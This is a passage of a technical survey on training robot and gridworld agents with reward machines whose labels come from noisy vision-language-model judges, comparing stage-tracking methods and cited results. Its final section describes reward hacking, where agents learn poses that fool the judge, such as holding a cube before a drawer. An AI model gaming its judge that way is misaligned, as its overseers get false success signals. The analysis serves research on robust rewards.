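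The opposite error, missing a forbidden event, may leave the robot searching for a cube that is out of reach. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, an operator took the tube out of the gripper partway through. A version of the system that detected the removal only through a 30-second timeout recovered in 24 of 40 trials, compared with 35 of 40 for a version with a trained detector. The researchers suggest that the robot may have disturbed the workspace before the timeout, while it was still acting on an instruction whose target was gone.

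### When the error comes

Some labels matter far more than others. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained ten agents in each of two gridworlds with perfect labels, then corrupted a share of the labels at random during testing. In the first world, the agent presses a button and looks for the cookie that appears in one of two rooms. The success rate fell from 100% to 84% with 10% of the labels corrupted, and to 61% with 30% corrupted.

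In the second world, signs in the first room show which symbol to collect and where. Even with 30% of labels corrupted, agents succeeded 97% of the time, and every failure came from collecting the wrong symbol. The first label that contains the signs determines which branch the automaton takes. If noise changes that label, the automaton enters the branch for a different symbol, and the agent then carries out the task for that symbol. Nodari and Cerutti point out that the agent is bound to fail even if the noise stops at that moment.

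### Errors that come in runs

Nodari and Cerutti's noise was independent from one step to the next, but a judge's errors are correlated because the same model judges nearly the same scene in consecutive frames. A judge with an average true positive rate of 0.9 could miss one frame in ten at random, which delays the robot briefly. With the same average, it could instead miss every frame in one episode out of ten, perhaps because of how the light falls on the drawer, and leave the robot permanently stuck.

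*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) includes a simulation in which a car had to follow another vehicle without hitting it. Detecting the vehicle in more than about 75% of frames brought no further improvement, and the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect on collisions.

For repeated yes-or-no answers, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers that $n$ correlated ones are worth. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors,

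$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 among the most accurate models, even though they came from different companies. With an average error correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent judgments, $n_{\text{eff}}$, approaches $1/\rho$ as the number of judgments $n$ grows. If the correlation across frames is 0.5, adding frames can never provide more evidence than two independent judgments. One model's errors on neighbouring frames are probably more strongly correlated than different models' errors on the same question.

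### A reward machine with hidden labels

Li and colleagues set up the general problem in 2024, in the paper that included the early GPT-4o test. Their setting consists of an environment that the agent sees only partly, a reward machine, the true labelling function $L$, and a judge $M$. They call the judge an abstraction model and allow it to return probabilities or other features as well as verdicts. The agent never sees $L$. It acts on the judge's outputs and its history $h_t$, which contains all its observations and actions so far. It receives the true reward, which the reward machine computes from the true labels, only during training.

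Their first theorem shows that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The hidden state consists of the environment state and the stage, and it changes as in the process that Toro Icarte and colleagues built for perfect labels. Here, though, the agent's observations depend only on the environment state, so it has to infer the stage, just as it has to infer where the cube is when the gripper hides it.

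The judge plays no part in this process, so the choice of judge does not change the optimal behaviour (the second theorem). The proof relies on the judge computing its outputs from the history, which the agent also has. An agent given a poor judge could ignore it, compute what a better judge would have returned, and act on that. The argument fails if the judge has a camera that the agent lacks, or if the reward comes from the verdicts instead of the true labels.

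The theorem applies to ideal agents with perfect memory and unlimited training. A real agent learns from limited experience, so in practice a good judge makes a large difference to what it learns, because the agent doesn't have to discover for itself what an open drawer looks like.

A third theorem shows that seeing the true labels would not change the optimal behaviour if the agent can observe the full state, because it could work the labels out. If the agent cannot observe the full state, seeing the labels might change the optimal behaviour. Li and colleagues give the example of an environment with two possible states, where each of two actions is rewarded in a different state and the agent's observations don't reveal which state it is in. The agent can only guess unless a true label reveals the state, in which case it can choose correctly every time.

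### Three ways to track the stage

Li and colleagues use a tracker to estimate the current stage from the judge's outputs, and a learned policy to choose actions based on that estimate and the history. The ideal estimate is $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each stage given everything the agent has observed. They compare three trackers.

**Hard tracking**, which they call Naive, feeds each verdict into the automaton as if it were true:

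$$\hat{u}_t = \delta_u(\hat{u}_{t-1}, M(h_t))$$

Each estimate depends on the one before, so an error passes into all later ones.

**Independent belief updating**, or IBU, keeps a belief over stages, meaning a probability for each. The judge returns a probability $M(h_t)[\sigma]$ for every possible label $\sigma$, and the new belief is

$$b_t(u) = \sum_{u'} \sum_{\sigma} \mathbb{1}[\delta_u(u', \sigma) = u] \; b_{t-1}(u') \; M(h_t)[\sigma]$$

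The tracker considers every pair of a possible previous stage and a possible label, and adds up the probabilities of the pairs whose transition leads to $u$. The multiplication treats each new output as evidence independent of the earlier outputs.

In **direct prediction of the stage**, which Li and colleagues call temporal dependency modelling (TDM), a model such as a recurrent neural network takes the whole history and returns the belief, $b_t = M(h_t)$, without an update rule. Because the model learns from histories labelled with the true stage, it can learn not to treat ten similar images in a row as ten separate pieces of evidence.

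Li and colleagues call a tracker consistent if some ideal judge would make it return exactly $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$ for every history. When the agent observes the full state, an ideal judge can output the true labels, so all three trackers are consistent. Under partial observability, only direct prediction is consistent.

The counterexample for hard tracking is a stage with a 50% chance of being the current one, which hard tracking can't express because it must name a single stage. The counterexample for IBU involves later evidence about an earlier event. Suppose the robot opens its gripper behind the raised drawer front, where the camera can't see, and the automaton has an arrow for the event "cube dropped into the drawer". A fair estimate of the chance that the cube dropped is 50%, so IBU moves half the probability to the next stage. A second later, the camera shows the cube stuck to the gripper,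 which means it never dropped. The probability of the next stage should return to zero, but IBU can move probability only along arrows and no arrow leads back, so no later answer from the judge, however accurate, can correct the error.

Direct prediction passes the consistency test almost by definition, since the ideal judge outputs the right answer. Consistency does not indicate how accurate a trained model will be.

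### Digging twice in the same place

Li and colleagues illustrate the trackers with a mining robot on a small grid. The robot earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. The four cells of the right-hand column contain real gold, and the robot's judge estimates a 0.8 probability of gold in each. Two cells nearer the start contain only pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold, and the judge estimates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 for them.

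With hard tracking, a verdict is yes if the chance is at least 0.5. One dig at the 0.6 cell therefore moves the automaton to "has gold", and the estimate keeps no record of the uncertainty.

With IBU, one dig at the 0.3 cell gives a belief of 0.3. A second dig at the same cell adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, so the belief becomes $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$. After $k$ digs, the belief is $1 - 0.7^k$.

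| Digs at the 0.3 cell | Belief under IBU | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The correct belief stays at 0.3 because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and digging again provides no new information. Even if the judge's 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, the belief will be wrong because the tracker combines the answers incorrectly. In this small grid, the tracker can easily avoid the error by updating only on the first dig at each cell, the rule Li and colleagues used for their third tracker. The rule fails with camera images because no two frames are identical, and someone would have to define which ones count as the same place.

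### What the agents learned to do

The other three environments were harder. In Traffic Light, a gridworld, the agent drives to collect a package and returns home, and it receives a penalty at the end if it ran a red light. The agent's only camera faces forwards. In Kitchen, the agent must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, and it can't see the kitchen from the foyer. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal.

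Li and colleagues trained neural-network judges on 2,000 episodes per environment of an agent acting at random. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the judges on the learning agent's own data, so unfamiliar images can't explain the errors there. The remaining explanation is that the camera didn't capture the information the judges needed.

| Environment | Hard tracking | IBU | Direct prediction |
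|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs at the same cell again and again | Digs at several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Often reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

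A reversing car can't see the light. The chance that the light is red is usually below 50%, so the hard tracker records no violation, and reversing is the quicker way through. IBU instead retains the probability of a violation, so the agent learns to face the light and wait.

In Kitchen the result is reversed. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. While the agent waits in the foyer, IBU reapplies that chance at every step, so the probability it assigns to a given chore being done rises as $1 - (2/3)^t$. After ten steps it puts the probability that all three are done at about 95%, when the correct figure is 1 in 27, or about 4%. The agent therefore has no reason to go in. Hard tracking does well here only because one third is below one half, so the tracker marks every chore as not done and the agent goes to look.

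A more accurate tracker therefore does not necessarily produce a more successful agent. Direct prediction estimated the stage best in all four environments on recordings of random behaviour. Yet all three trackers were good enough for Colour Matching, because the judge is uncertain mainly when the car is at the edge of a pillar's range, and the agents learned to drive closer. In the drawer task, a robot could similarly move its gripper out of the way before the judge assesses the drawer.

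Overall, agents using direct prediction learned about as fast as an agent with oracle labels, and their final performance was about as good in every environment. Agents with a memory but no access to the reward machine's structure made little progress in any environment.

### True rewards did not prevent the mistakes

All these agents trained on true rewards. Delivering pyrite earned no reward, and crossing on red brought the penalty whether or not the tracker had recorded it. The strange behaviour therefore comes from bad tracking, not from a corrupted reward. An agent whose estimate is "has gold" after digging up either mineral gets a reward on some trips to the depot and nothing on others, and it cannot use the estimate to tell these trips apart. The policies had other information about the past, but apparently they did not learn to use it to correct the tracker.

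If the reward also came from the verdicts, the agent would get the same reward for delivering pyrite as for delivering gold, and it would have no reason to change. Li and colleagues did not study agents trained in that way.

In 2024, they tested GPT-4o only on tracking, without training an agent with it. They asked the model for the colour of the cell containing the car in Traffic Light and fed its answers to hard tracking and IBU on 100 recorded episodes. Both trackers can use a general-purpose model directly because they need only answers about propositions.

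Direct prediction requires training histories labelled with the true stage of the particular automaton, and a new task requires new training. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the model to learn. A tracking error would be dangerous if one of those rare transitions marked a forbidden event.

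## Keeping a probability for each stage

With hard tracking, a single false yes advances the task. Independent belief updating (IBU) spreads the probability over several stages, but it treats every repeated answer as new evidence. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon extend IBU by giving the tracker the judge's error rates on each proposition and the labels that can occur at each stage. A verdict that is implausible given either of these then changes the stage probabilities only a little.

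### The belief update

Let $L$ be the true label and $\tilde{L}$ the label that the judge reports. For every pair of stages and every reported label, the tracker uses an entry of what Parac and Ardon call the transition-emission matrix:

$$C[u, u', \tilde{L}] = \sum_{L} P(L \mid u) \; \mathbb{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u'] \; P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$$

This is the probability that the automaton moves from $u$ to $u'$ and the judge reports $\tilde{L}$. The label prior $P(L \mid u)$ is the chance that label $L$ holds while the automaton is at stage $u$. The indicator keeps only the labels that lead from $u$ to $u'$. The last factor is the chance that the judge reports $\tilde{L}$ when the truth is $L$, and it is a product over the propositions:

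$$P(\tilde{L} \mid L) = \prod_{p} P(\tilde{L}_p \mid L_p)$$

The judge outputs "yes" with probability $\text{TPR}_p$ (its true positive rate) if $p$ is true and with probability $\text{FPR}_p$ (its false positive rate) if $p$ is false.

The belief starts with probability 1 on $u_0$. After each reported label, the tracker multiplies, adds and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$b_t(u') = \frac{\sum_{u} b_{t-1}(u) \, C[u, u', \tilde{L}_{t-1}]}{\sum_{u''} \sum_{u} b_{t-1}(u) \, C[u, u'', \tilde{L}_{t-1}]}$$

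The rescaling lets the tracker revise its estimate of the past, which IBU cannot do. A stage loses probability if the reported label is unlikely at that stage. In the earlier example of the cube stuck to the gripper, suppose the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.05. One "no" to "is the cube in the drawer?" then lowers the belief that it is there from 50% to about 10%, and a second lowers it to about 1%, even if the automaton has no arrow back to an earlier stage.

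The policy receives the whole belief along with the image, so it can learn to act differently when the stage is uncertain.

### One verdict against two

Parac and Ardon illustrate the update with a two-stage GeoGrid machine that ends when the agent reaches a red object. Of the 64 cells, 58 are empty and six hold one object each. The label prior is therefore 58/64 for the empty label and 1/64 for each colour-shape pair. Every other label, including "red" without a shape, has a prior of zero because every object has both a colour and a shape.

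Suppose each proposition has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and the judge reports only "red". Either the cell is empty and the verdict is a false yes, or the agent is on a red object and the judge missed its shape. The weights of these two explanations are

$$\tfrac{58}{64} \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.95^4 \approx 0.0369 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{2}{64} \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.95^3 \approx 0.0024$$

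Other explanations, such as the judge missing both properties of a green circle, add almost nothing. After rescaling, 0.94 of the probability stays on the start stage, whereas hard tracking would have ended the task.

If the judge reports both "red" and "circle", the cell can be empty only if both yes verdicts are wrong. The weight for staying falls to about 0.002, the weight for moving rises to about 0.011, and 0.84 of the probability moves to the accepting stage.

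The probability in the first case is low partly because red objects are rare. Given only the red verdict and the share of cells with a red object, the chance that the agent is on a red object would be 37%. The missing shape lowers it to 6%.

### Locks and impossible labels

In the robot scene, most propositions describe lasting conditions, and the language model has already stated for each stage which of them hold and which could change at the next step. A program turns these answers into probabilities. A condition that is true and cannot change gets 1, one that is true but can change gets $1 - \epsilon$, one that is false but can change gets $\epsilon$, and one that is false and cannot change gets 0. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, an unlocked drawer that is still shut has a 1 in 200 chance of being open in the next frame. (For GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, $\epsilon$ is 0.116. That looks arbitrary,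 but it produces the ratio of 58 to 1 between an empty cell and any one object.)

The zero priors make the extra stages for physical preconditions effective. At the stage where the drawer is locked, "open" has a prior of zero, so the tracker treats any report of an open drawer as the judge's error. The belief can reach the open stage only through the unlocked one. This reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes about whether the drawer is open, which Gemma judged correctly in only 75% of frames, compared with 98% for whether it was locked.

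A probability of zero can also keep the tracker from registering something that has happened. Suppose the drawer could jam open while its lock showed red, contrary to the scene description. However many correct "open" verdicts the tracker received, it would not register the drawer as open until it also had evidence that somebody had released the lock. A designer should reserve zeros for things that can't happen and use a small $\epsilon$ elsewhere.

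### Rewards from a belief

An ordinary reward machine pays when it changes stage, but a belief may move only part of the way. Parac and Ardon therefore track $\alpha_t(u)$, the total reward the machine would be expected to have paid by time $t$ if it is now at stage $u$:

$$\alpha_t(u') = \frac{\sum_u b_{t-1}(u) \, C[u, u', \tilde{L}_{t-1}] \, \big(\alpha_{t-1}(u) + \delta_r(u, u')\big)}{\sum_u b_{t-1}(u) \, C[u, u', \tilde{L}_{t-1}]}$$

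Averaging over the belief gives the expected total so far, and the agent's reward is the change in that total:

$$r_t = \sum_u b_t(u) \, \alpha_t(u) - \sum_u b_{t-1}(u) \, \alpha_{t-1}(u)$$

In the GeoGrid example, suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching a red object. The expected total reward is then the probability of the accepting stage, which is 0.06 after the verdict "red" alone and 0.84 after "red and circle". If the tracker always assigns probability 1 to a single stage, the formula gives the ordinary reward.

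Because each reward is a difference, the rewards of an episode add up to the final expected total. If a belief rises to 0.84, falls to 0.3 and rises again, the agent receives 0.84, loses 0.54 and then receives only the amount of the new rise. Apart from a small effect of discounting, the agent therefore gains nothing by making the belief waver. It can still gain by ending the episode with a belief that is wrong in its favour.

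To guide the agent between steps, Parac and Ardon also give each stage a value based on its distance from the final reward, with a discount of 0.9 per transition. In the drawer machine from the first section, which pays 1 at the end, the values of $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. Progress scores from the vision-language model, between 0 and 1 for each proposition, fill in the space between them. If the score for the next arrow is $v$, the value at stage $u$ is

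$$(1 - v) \, V(u) + v \, \big(r + \gamma V(u')\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot at $u_1$ that is halfway to putting the cube in the drawer has a value of about 0.85. When several arrows leave a stage, the value is the largest of their results. The tracker averages these values over the belief, and the agent receives the discounted change from one step to the next as extra reward. A reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

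Stage values alone made learning faster on GeoGrid. Adding the progress scores sometimes sped up early training further, but it made little difference to final success, except on one task where errors in the scores lowered it. For an arrow that needs two propositions, the method takes the lower of their scores, which can be too optimistic. For example, an agent standing between a red triangle and a blue circle is close to both "on red" and "on a circle", even though the red circle may be on the far side of the grid.

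### Results on the robot scene

Parac and Ardon trained agents offline with three trackers, using the same recordings and verdicts for each. A fourth group used the belief tracker with oracle labels. Each figure is the average success across five training runs.

| Task | Hard tracking | IBU | Belief with label prior | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
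| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The full belief tracker matched oracle labels on three tasks and fell well short only on "Close and lock both". On GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, where the verdicts are almost always right, the choice of tracker hardly mattered. One MiniWorld task reached only 0.58 even with oracle labels, so better tracking could not have fixed its low score.

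IBU also keeps a probability for each stage, but it did no better than hard tracking on any of the four robot tasks. Most of the full tracker's improvement must therefore come from its information about the scene, not from using probabilities as such.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the belief from that of the extra stages for preconditions. The automata for hard tracking and IBU left out those stages because they exist to support the label prior. A hard tracker that required "unlocked" before accepting "open" might also have done better than 0.59, at least while the lock was still on.

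### Results with random errors

A test on GeoGrid avoids this problem because all three trackers used the same automaton. Parac and Ardon started with correct labels and flipped each one with a fixed probability, during both training and evaluation. In the Logic task, the agent visits all six objects in a set colour order. In the Safety task, it visits three colours while avoiding triangles.

| Task | Flip rate | Episodes in which hard tracking had a wrong stage | Success: hard tracking | Success: IBU | Success: belief |
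|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Logic | 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Safety | 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

On Logic at the two lower flip rates, hard tracking's success rate nearly equals the share of episodes in which the tracked stage was never wrong, so its agents apparently recovered from very few tracking errors. The belief tracker did better at every rate, and its lead grew with the noise. IBU did very poorly on Logic because its flat prior, which treats all labels as equally plausible, spread the probability over too many stages.

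The tracker takes the judge's error rates as input, so Parac and Ardon also tested it with wrong rates on the Logic task. Assuming half the true flip rate did not lower success. Assuming double the true rate lowered success only from 0.79 to 0.77 when the true rate was 2%, but from 0.52 to zero when it was 5%.

The update formula suggests why. When the judge correctly reports "red and circle", a tracker set to a 5% error rate assigns a probability of about 86% to the red circle, while one set to 10% assigns only about 57%. Over six objects in a row, those probabilities multiply to about 40% and 3%. The second tracker would hardly ever recognize a finished task, so the agent would have almost no reward to learn from. For a long task, overestimating the error rates to be safe may do more damage than underestimating them.

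### Why the window verdicts did so little harm

In the robot scene, Gemma's verdicts on "the window is fully open" were barely better than guessing, yet agents succeeded as often as they did with oracle labels on both tasks that require an open window.

Part of the answer may be that the tracker accounts for how poor these verdicts are. Gemma answered yes in 40% of the frames with a fully open window and in 30% of the others, so a yes multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and a no by about 0.86. The belief depends much more on the verdict about the lock, which Gemma judges well, but that verdict doesn't show whether the robot then opened the window.

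When labels are interpolated between every tenth frame, a hundred frames of an open window contain only about ten separate weak verdicts, which justify multiplying the odds by about 1.2. If the errors in all hundred frames were independent, the factor would typically be about nine, which is useful evidence.

The recordings may also help. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) found that agents trained offline can learn good policies from wrong rewards, even from a reward that is zero everywhere. Offline methods are pessimistic about anything the data does not cover, so the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour, and a suitable set of recordings can provide much of the guidance that would otherwise come from the reward. In the robot scene, an agent that imitated the recordings without any reward opened both the drawer and the window in 60% of episodes.

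This cannot be the whole explanation either. Imitation completed the task with the cube and the window in 1% of episodes, compared with 73% for the belief tracker. Hard tracking used the same recordings and learning algorithm but reached 59% on the opening task, no better than imitation. The reward from the belief tracker must have carried useful information, though perhaps very little of it came from the window verdicts. A direct test would replace those verdicts with random ones at the same rates. If success stayed at 0.98, the window question contributes nothing.

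"Close and lock both" is the exception, and Parac and Ardon attribute its low score to Gemma having difficulty recognizing a closed drawer and window. The drawer results fit this explanation, because Gemma classified a third of the shut drawers as open. The explanation fits the window less well, because Gemma was right more often when the window was not fully open than when it was fully open.

The learning algorithm also made a large difference. Implicit Q-Learning produced the 0.53, while Flow Q-Learning reached 0.92 on this task with the same verdicts and reward. Flow Q-Learning did worse on the two cube tasks, scoring 0.61 against Implicit Q-Learning's 0.87 on one and 0.47 against 0.73 on the other. Parac and Ardon conclude that Flow Q-Learning is more robust to the labelling errors here, but they did not run it with oracle labels or hard tracking, so it may suit this task better for other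 reasons. Either way, Gemma's mistakes don't always cause a gap as large as the one between 0.53 and 0.97, and a designer can't predict an agent's success from the judge's accuracy alone.

### When the judge repeats its mistake

The update multiplies in every frame's verdict as if the judge's errors were independent. Suppose the drawer is shut but unlocked, the prior chance that it opens in any one frame is 0.005, and the judge has rates of 0.9 and 0.05. A shadow then makes the judge say "open". After one such verdict, the belief that the drawer is open is

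$$\frac{0.005 \cdot 0.9}{0.005 \cdot 0.9 + 0.995 \cdot 0.05} \approx 0.08$$

Putting the same verdict through the update again raises the belief to 63%, and a third one raises it to 97%.

This would be reasonable if the errors were independent, because the judge would then give three false yeses in a row only once in 8,000 tries. But if the shadow stays where it is, all three verdicts come from a single mistake, which happens once in 20 tries, and the belief should stay near 8%. The belief update has gained the robot about two frames compared with hard tracking. The lock offers no protection because the drawer is already unlocked.

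Visual judges probably make mistakes that persist from frame to frame. In an informal review of errors, Navasardyan and colleagues noticed that Gemma passed attempts in which a bowl sat upside down for the whole recording or a knife lay across the opening. More frames of the same bowl would have done little to correct these verdicts. The researchers also traced several errors to the camera's viewpoint, which stays the same when the camera is fixed.

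The interpolated labels in the robot scene create the same kind of repetition. One false verdict on a sampled frame can turn into about ten identical labels. With Gemma's measured rates for the drawer, 0.90 and 0.33, each label counts for less, but ten in a row still raise the belief from 0.5% to about 99%. This error can be corrected because the drawer's automaton has arrows back, and four correct "no" labels would reduce the belief to about 3%. A false report of a forbidden event cannot be corrected this way. The GeoGrid test does not measure this weakness because its random flips were independent.

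*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) explains that a general solution is hard because a tracker may need the joint distribution of every proposition at every step so far to handle dependencies between time steps correctly. Predicting the stage directly avoids this but requires training histories labelled with the true stage.

An option that takes less computation is to update the belief only when the view has changed, or once every ten frames, with $\epsilon$ adjusted to the longer interval. A designer could choose the interval by measuring how long false yes verdicts last, though neither schedule would help with an error that lasts for a whole episode.

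### Tracking objects between questions

Another way to avoid repeated errors is to query the vision-language model only at the start of an episode, as Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do in *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs*. From the first image and the instruction, the model generates a list of subgoals, such as "the red cube is in the red bowl", and outputs yes or no for each. After that, SAM 2, a video object-tracking model, provides a box around each object.

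The vision-language model also writes two short functions for each subgoal. One returns the positions where the object could be if the subgoal holds, and the other returns the positions where the object could be if the subgoal doesn't hold. The tracker compares the object's observed position with both sets.

The tracker represents its estimate with 100 particles, each a guess at the status of all the subgoals, with a value between 0 and 1 for each subgoal. At every step, the particles shift slightly, and those that agree with the observed positions gain weight. The tracker then draws a new set in which heavier particles appear more often. The weighted average is the estimated status, and the agent's reward depends on how that estimate changes. The result is a useful score but not a calibrated probability, because the weights are distances rather than error rates measured on labelled data.

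Zhao and colleagues measured how often this method correctly identified the status of subgoals in 50 simulated recordings per task. They compared it with asking the same model, Qwen2-VL-72B, at every step.

| Task | Asking at every step | Asking once, then tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Put cubes in bowls of the same colour | 68.8% | 94.6% |
| Stack a tower | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| Make a line | 63.6% | 91.0% |
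| Clear a desk into a drawer | 83.3% | 93.0% |

Even with a random starting estimate, the tracker was right 81.7% of the time on the first task. So tracking alone was more accurate than querying the model at every step, and starting from the model's initial answers added another 13 percentage points. The models date from 2024, and a current one would presumably do better when queried at every step.

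In simulation, agents trained on these rewards completed about as many subgoals as agents trained on rewards from the simulator's true state. They also recovered well from disturbances, finishing the desk task in 80% of trials when the drawer closed at random.

The method requires a first image that shows every relevant object, and subgoals that the program can check from the objects' positions. The program can check whether a cube is in a bowl, but probably not whether a plug is only nearly inserted. The method also has no automaton, so the tracker estimates which conditions hold now but has no stage to record the order in which the robot achieved them.

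### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

All these trackers require a list of steps supplied in advance. Prob-IRM, from the October 2026 paper by Parac and colleagues, learns the automaton from labels that are sometimes wrong, while the agent learns to act. The agent has a noisy sensor for each proposition, but it knows for certain when an episode ends and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is supervising.

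The method first converts each sensor reading into a probability. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time and two squares in a grid of 108 have coffee. When the sensor fires, the chance of coffee is only 65%, because coffee is rare. For each recorded episode, a program then draws ten possible versions of what happened, each with a 65% chance of including coffee at that step.

ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples, searches for an automaton that explains these versions. It minimizes the length of the rules plus a penalty for every example they fail to explain. More frequent sequences carry larger penalties, so the learner can ignore a rare sensor error instead of adding a stage for it.

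The agent uses IBU to keep a probability for each stage of the current automaton. Its main reward at each step is the rise in the probability that it has succeeded, minus the rise in the probability that it has failed. At the end of an episode, the program compares these probabilities with the known outcome. If the two disagree too much on average, ILASP looks for a new automaton, and the agent adopts it only if it scores better than the current one. The agent then starts learning its policy from scratch.

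Parac and colleagues tested this in a gridworld office and in a box of moving balls, with sensor confidence of 100%, 90% or 80%. In most cases, agents eventually performed about as well as agents with a handwritten automaton, though they took longer to reach that level. The exception was the task of visiting four places in order at 80% confidence, where one set of maps was especially difficult. An older method that treats every label as true did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

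In these main tests, usually only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. When all the sensors were noisy on the coffee task, the learned automaton did better than the handwritten one. At every step there is a small chance that the coffee and office sensors both fire falsely, and IBU adds up these chances until the belief in success is high enough to end the episode. Probability happened to reach the accepting stage more slowly in the learned automaton.

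Repeated labels cause the same problem as in the drawer example. If the agent stands still and receives the same 65% reading three times, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. But when they replaced the simulated sensors with trained linear classifiers, neither the learned nor the handwritten automaton produced fully successful agents. Such a classifier presumably gives the same wrong answer whenever the agent is in the same place, so it resembles a visual judge more closely than a simulated sensor does.

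Long tasks are a more serious problem. At 80% confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse on four and much worse on five. The chance of recording a successful episode without a sensor error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and the learner needs enough of those episodes to find the right automaton. The search for an automaton, which ILASP runs, can also take up much of the running time, averaging 27% on the four-place task at 80% confidence and reaching 75% in the worst case.

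The preference for short automata has another drawback. If the office can be reached only through the coffee room, every successful episode includes coffee, and an automaton that requires only the office fits all the data. The learner therefore leaves out the coffee step. In the robot scene, it would leave out "unlocked" for the same reason, and with it the stage that keeps a false "open" from advancing the task. Parac and colleagues suggest giving the learner counterexamples, meaning sequences that the automaton would accept but the environment could never produce. They have not yet built this into the method, so a designer who wants the protection has to add the precondition by hand.

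## How agents learn to satisfy the judge instead of the task

The error rates that a belief tracker relies on are measured on recordings, and they may no longer hold once an agent trains on the judge's verdicts. Training makes any behaviour that earned reward more frequent. If some odd position of the gripper makes the judge answer yes by mistake, that position earns the same reward as finishing the step, and the agent will return to it. This is judge exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking. With enough attempts, the agent can find such positions without knowing anything about the judge.

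Suppose an untrained robot puts the cube in the drawer in 1% of its attempts. In another 0.1%, it holds the cube in front of the opening so that the cube looks as if it is inside. The judge answers yes in both cases and no in all others. On recordings of these attempts, 91% of its yes verdicts are correct and its false positive rate is 0.1%. But holding the cube up is easier than placing it, so the robot may learn to do that instead. If the trained robot holds the cube up in 90% of attempts and places it in 5%, only about 5% of the judge's yes verdicts are correct and its false positive rate is 95%, even though it gives each image the same answer as before.

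In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task, with a vision-language model's yes-or-no verdicts as its only reward. The model tended to report success too early, sometimes when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward from the judge rose, but the robot never completed the task.

### Why a false yes may cost more than a false no

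Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that false positives harm learning more than false negatives. In their setting, the true reward comes only at the end of a long task, and an expert has written a list of instructions leading up to it. A pointer marks the current instruction. The judge scores how well the agent's recent behaviour matches that instruction, and the agent receives the score as extra reward. A false positive is a positive score for behaviour that doesn't satisfy the instruction, and a false negative is a score near zero for behaviour that does.

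They treat the extra reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still expect from state $s$. The correct value is $V^*(s)$, the expected reward under the best policy. If the only true reward is 1 at the goal and the discount is $\gamma$, a state $k$ steps from the goal has value $\gamma^k$. If the agent gets credit for opening a drawer that is still shut, it will have to come back and open it, so it is further from the goal than the estimate implies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that looks 50 steps from the goal but is 100 steps away gets a value of 0.61 instead of 0.37.

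An earlier result by Cheng and colleagues limits how much an agent can lose by relying on such an estimate. The loss is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the estimate as it rises, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best value under the altered reward. The sum over $V^* - h$ covers the states that the best policy would visit, and it grows when the estimate is too low. Since $h$ is never negative, this sum is largest when the judge never says yes at all. The sum over $h - \tilde V^*$ covers the states that the agent itself visits, and it grows when the estimate is too high. Here Huang and colleagues find no comparable limit, because the agent moves towards states with inflated estimates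 and then meets more of them.

This argument compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that a false yes does more damage in any particular task. Evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Correct rewards with errors added

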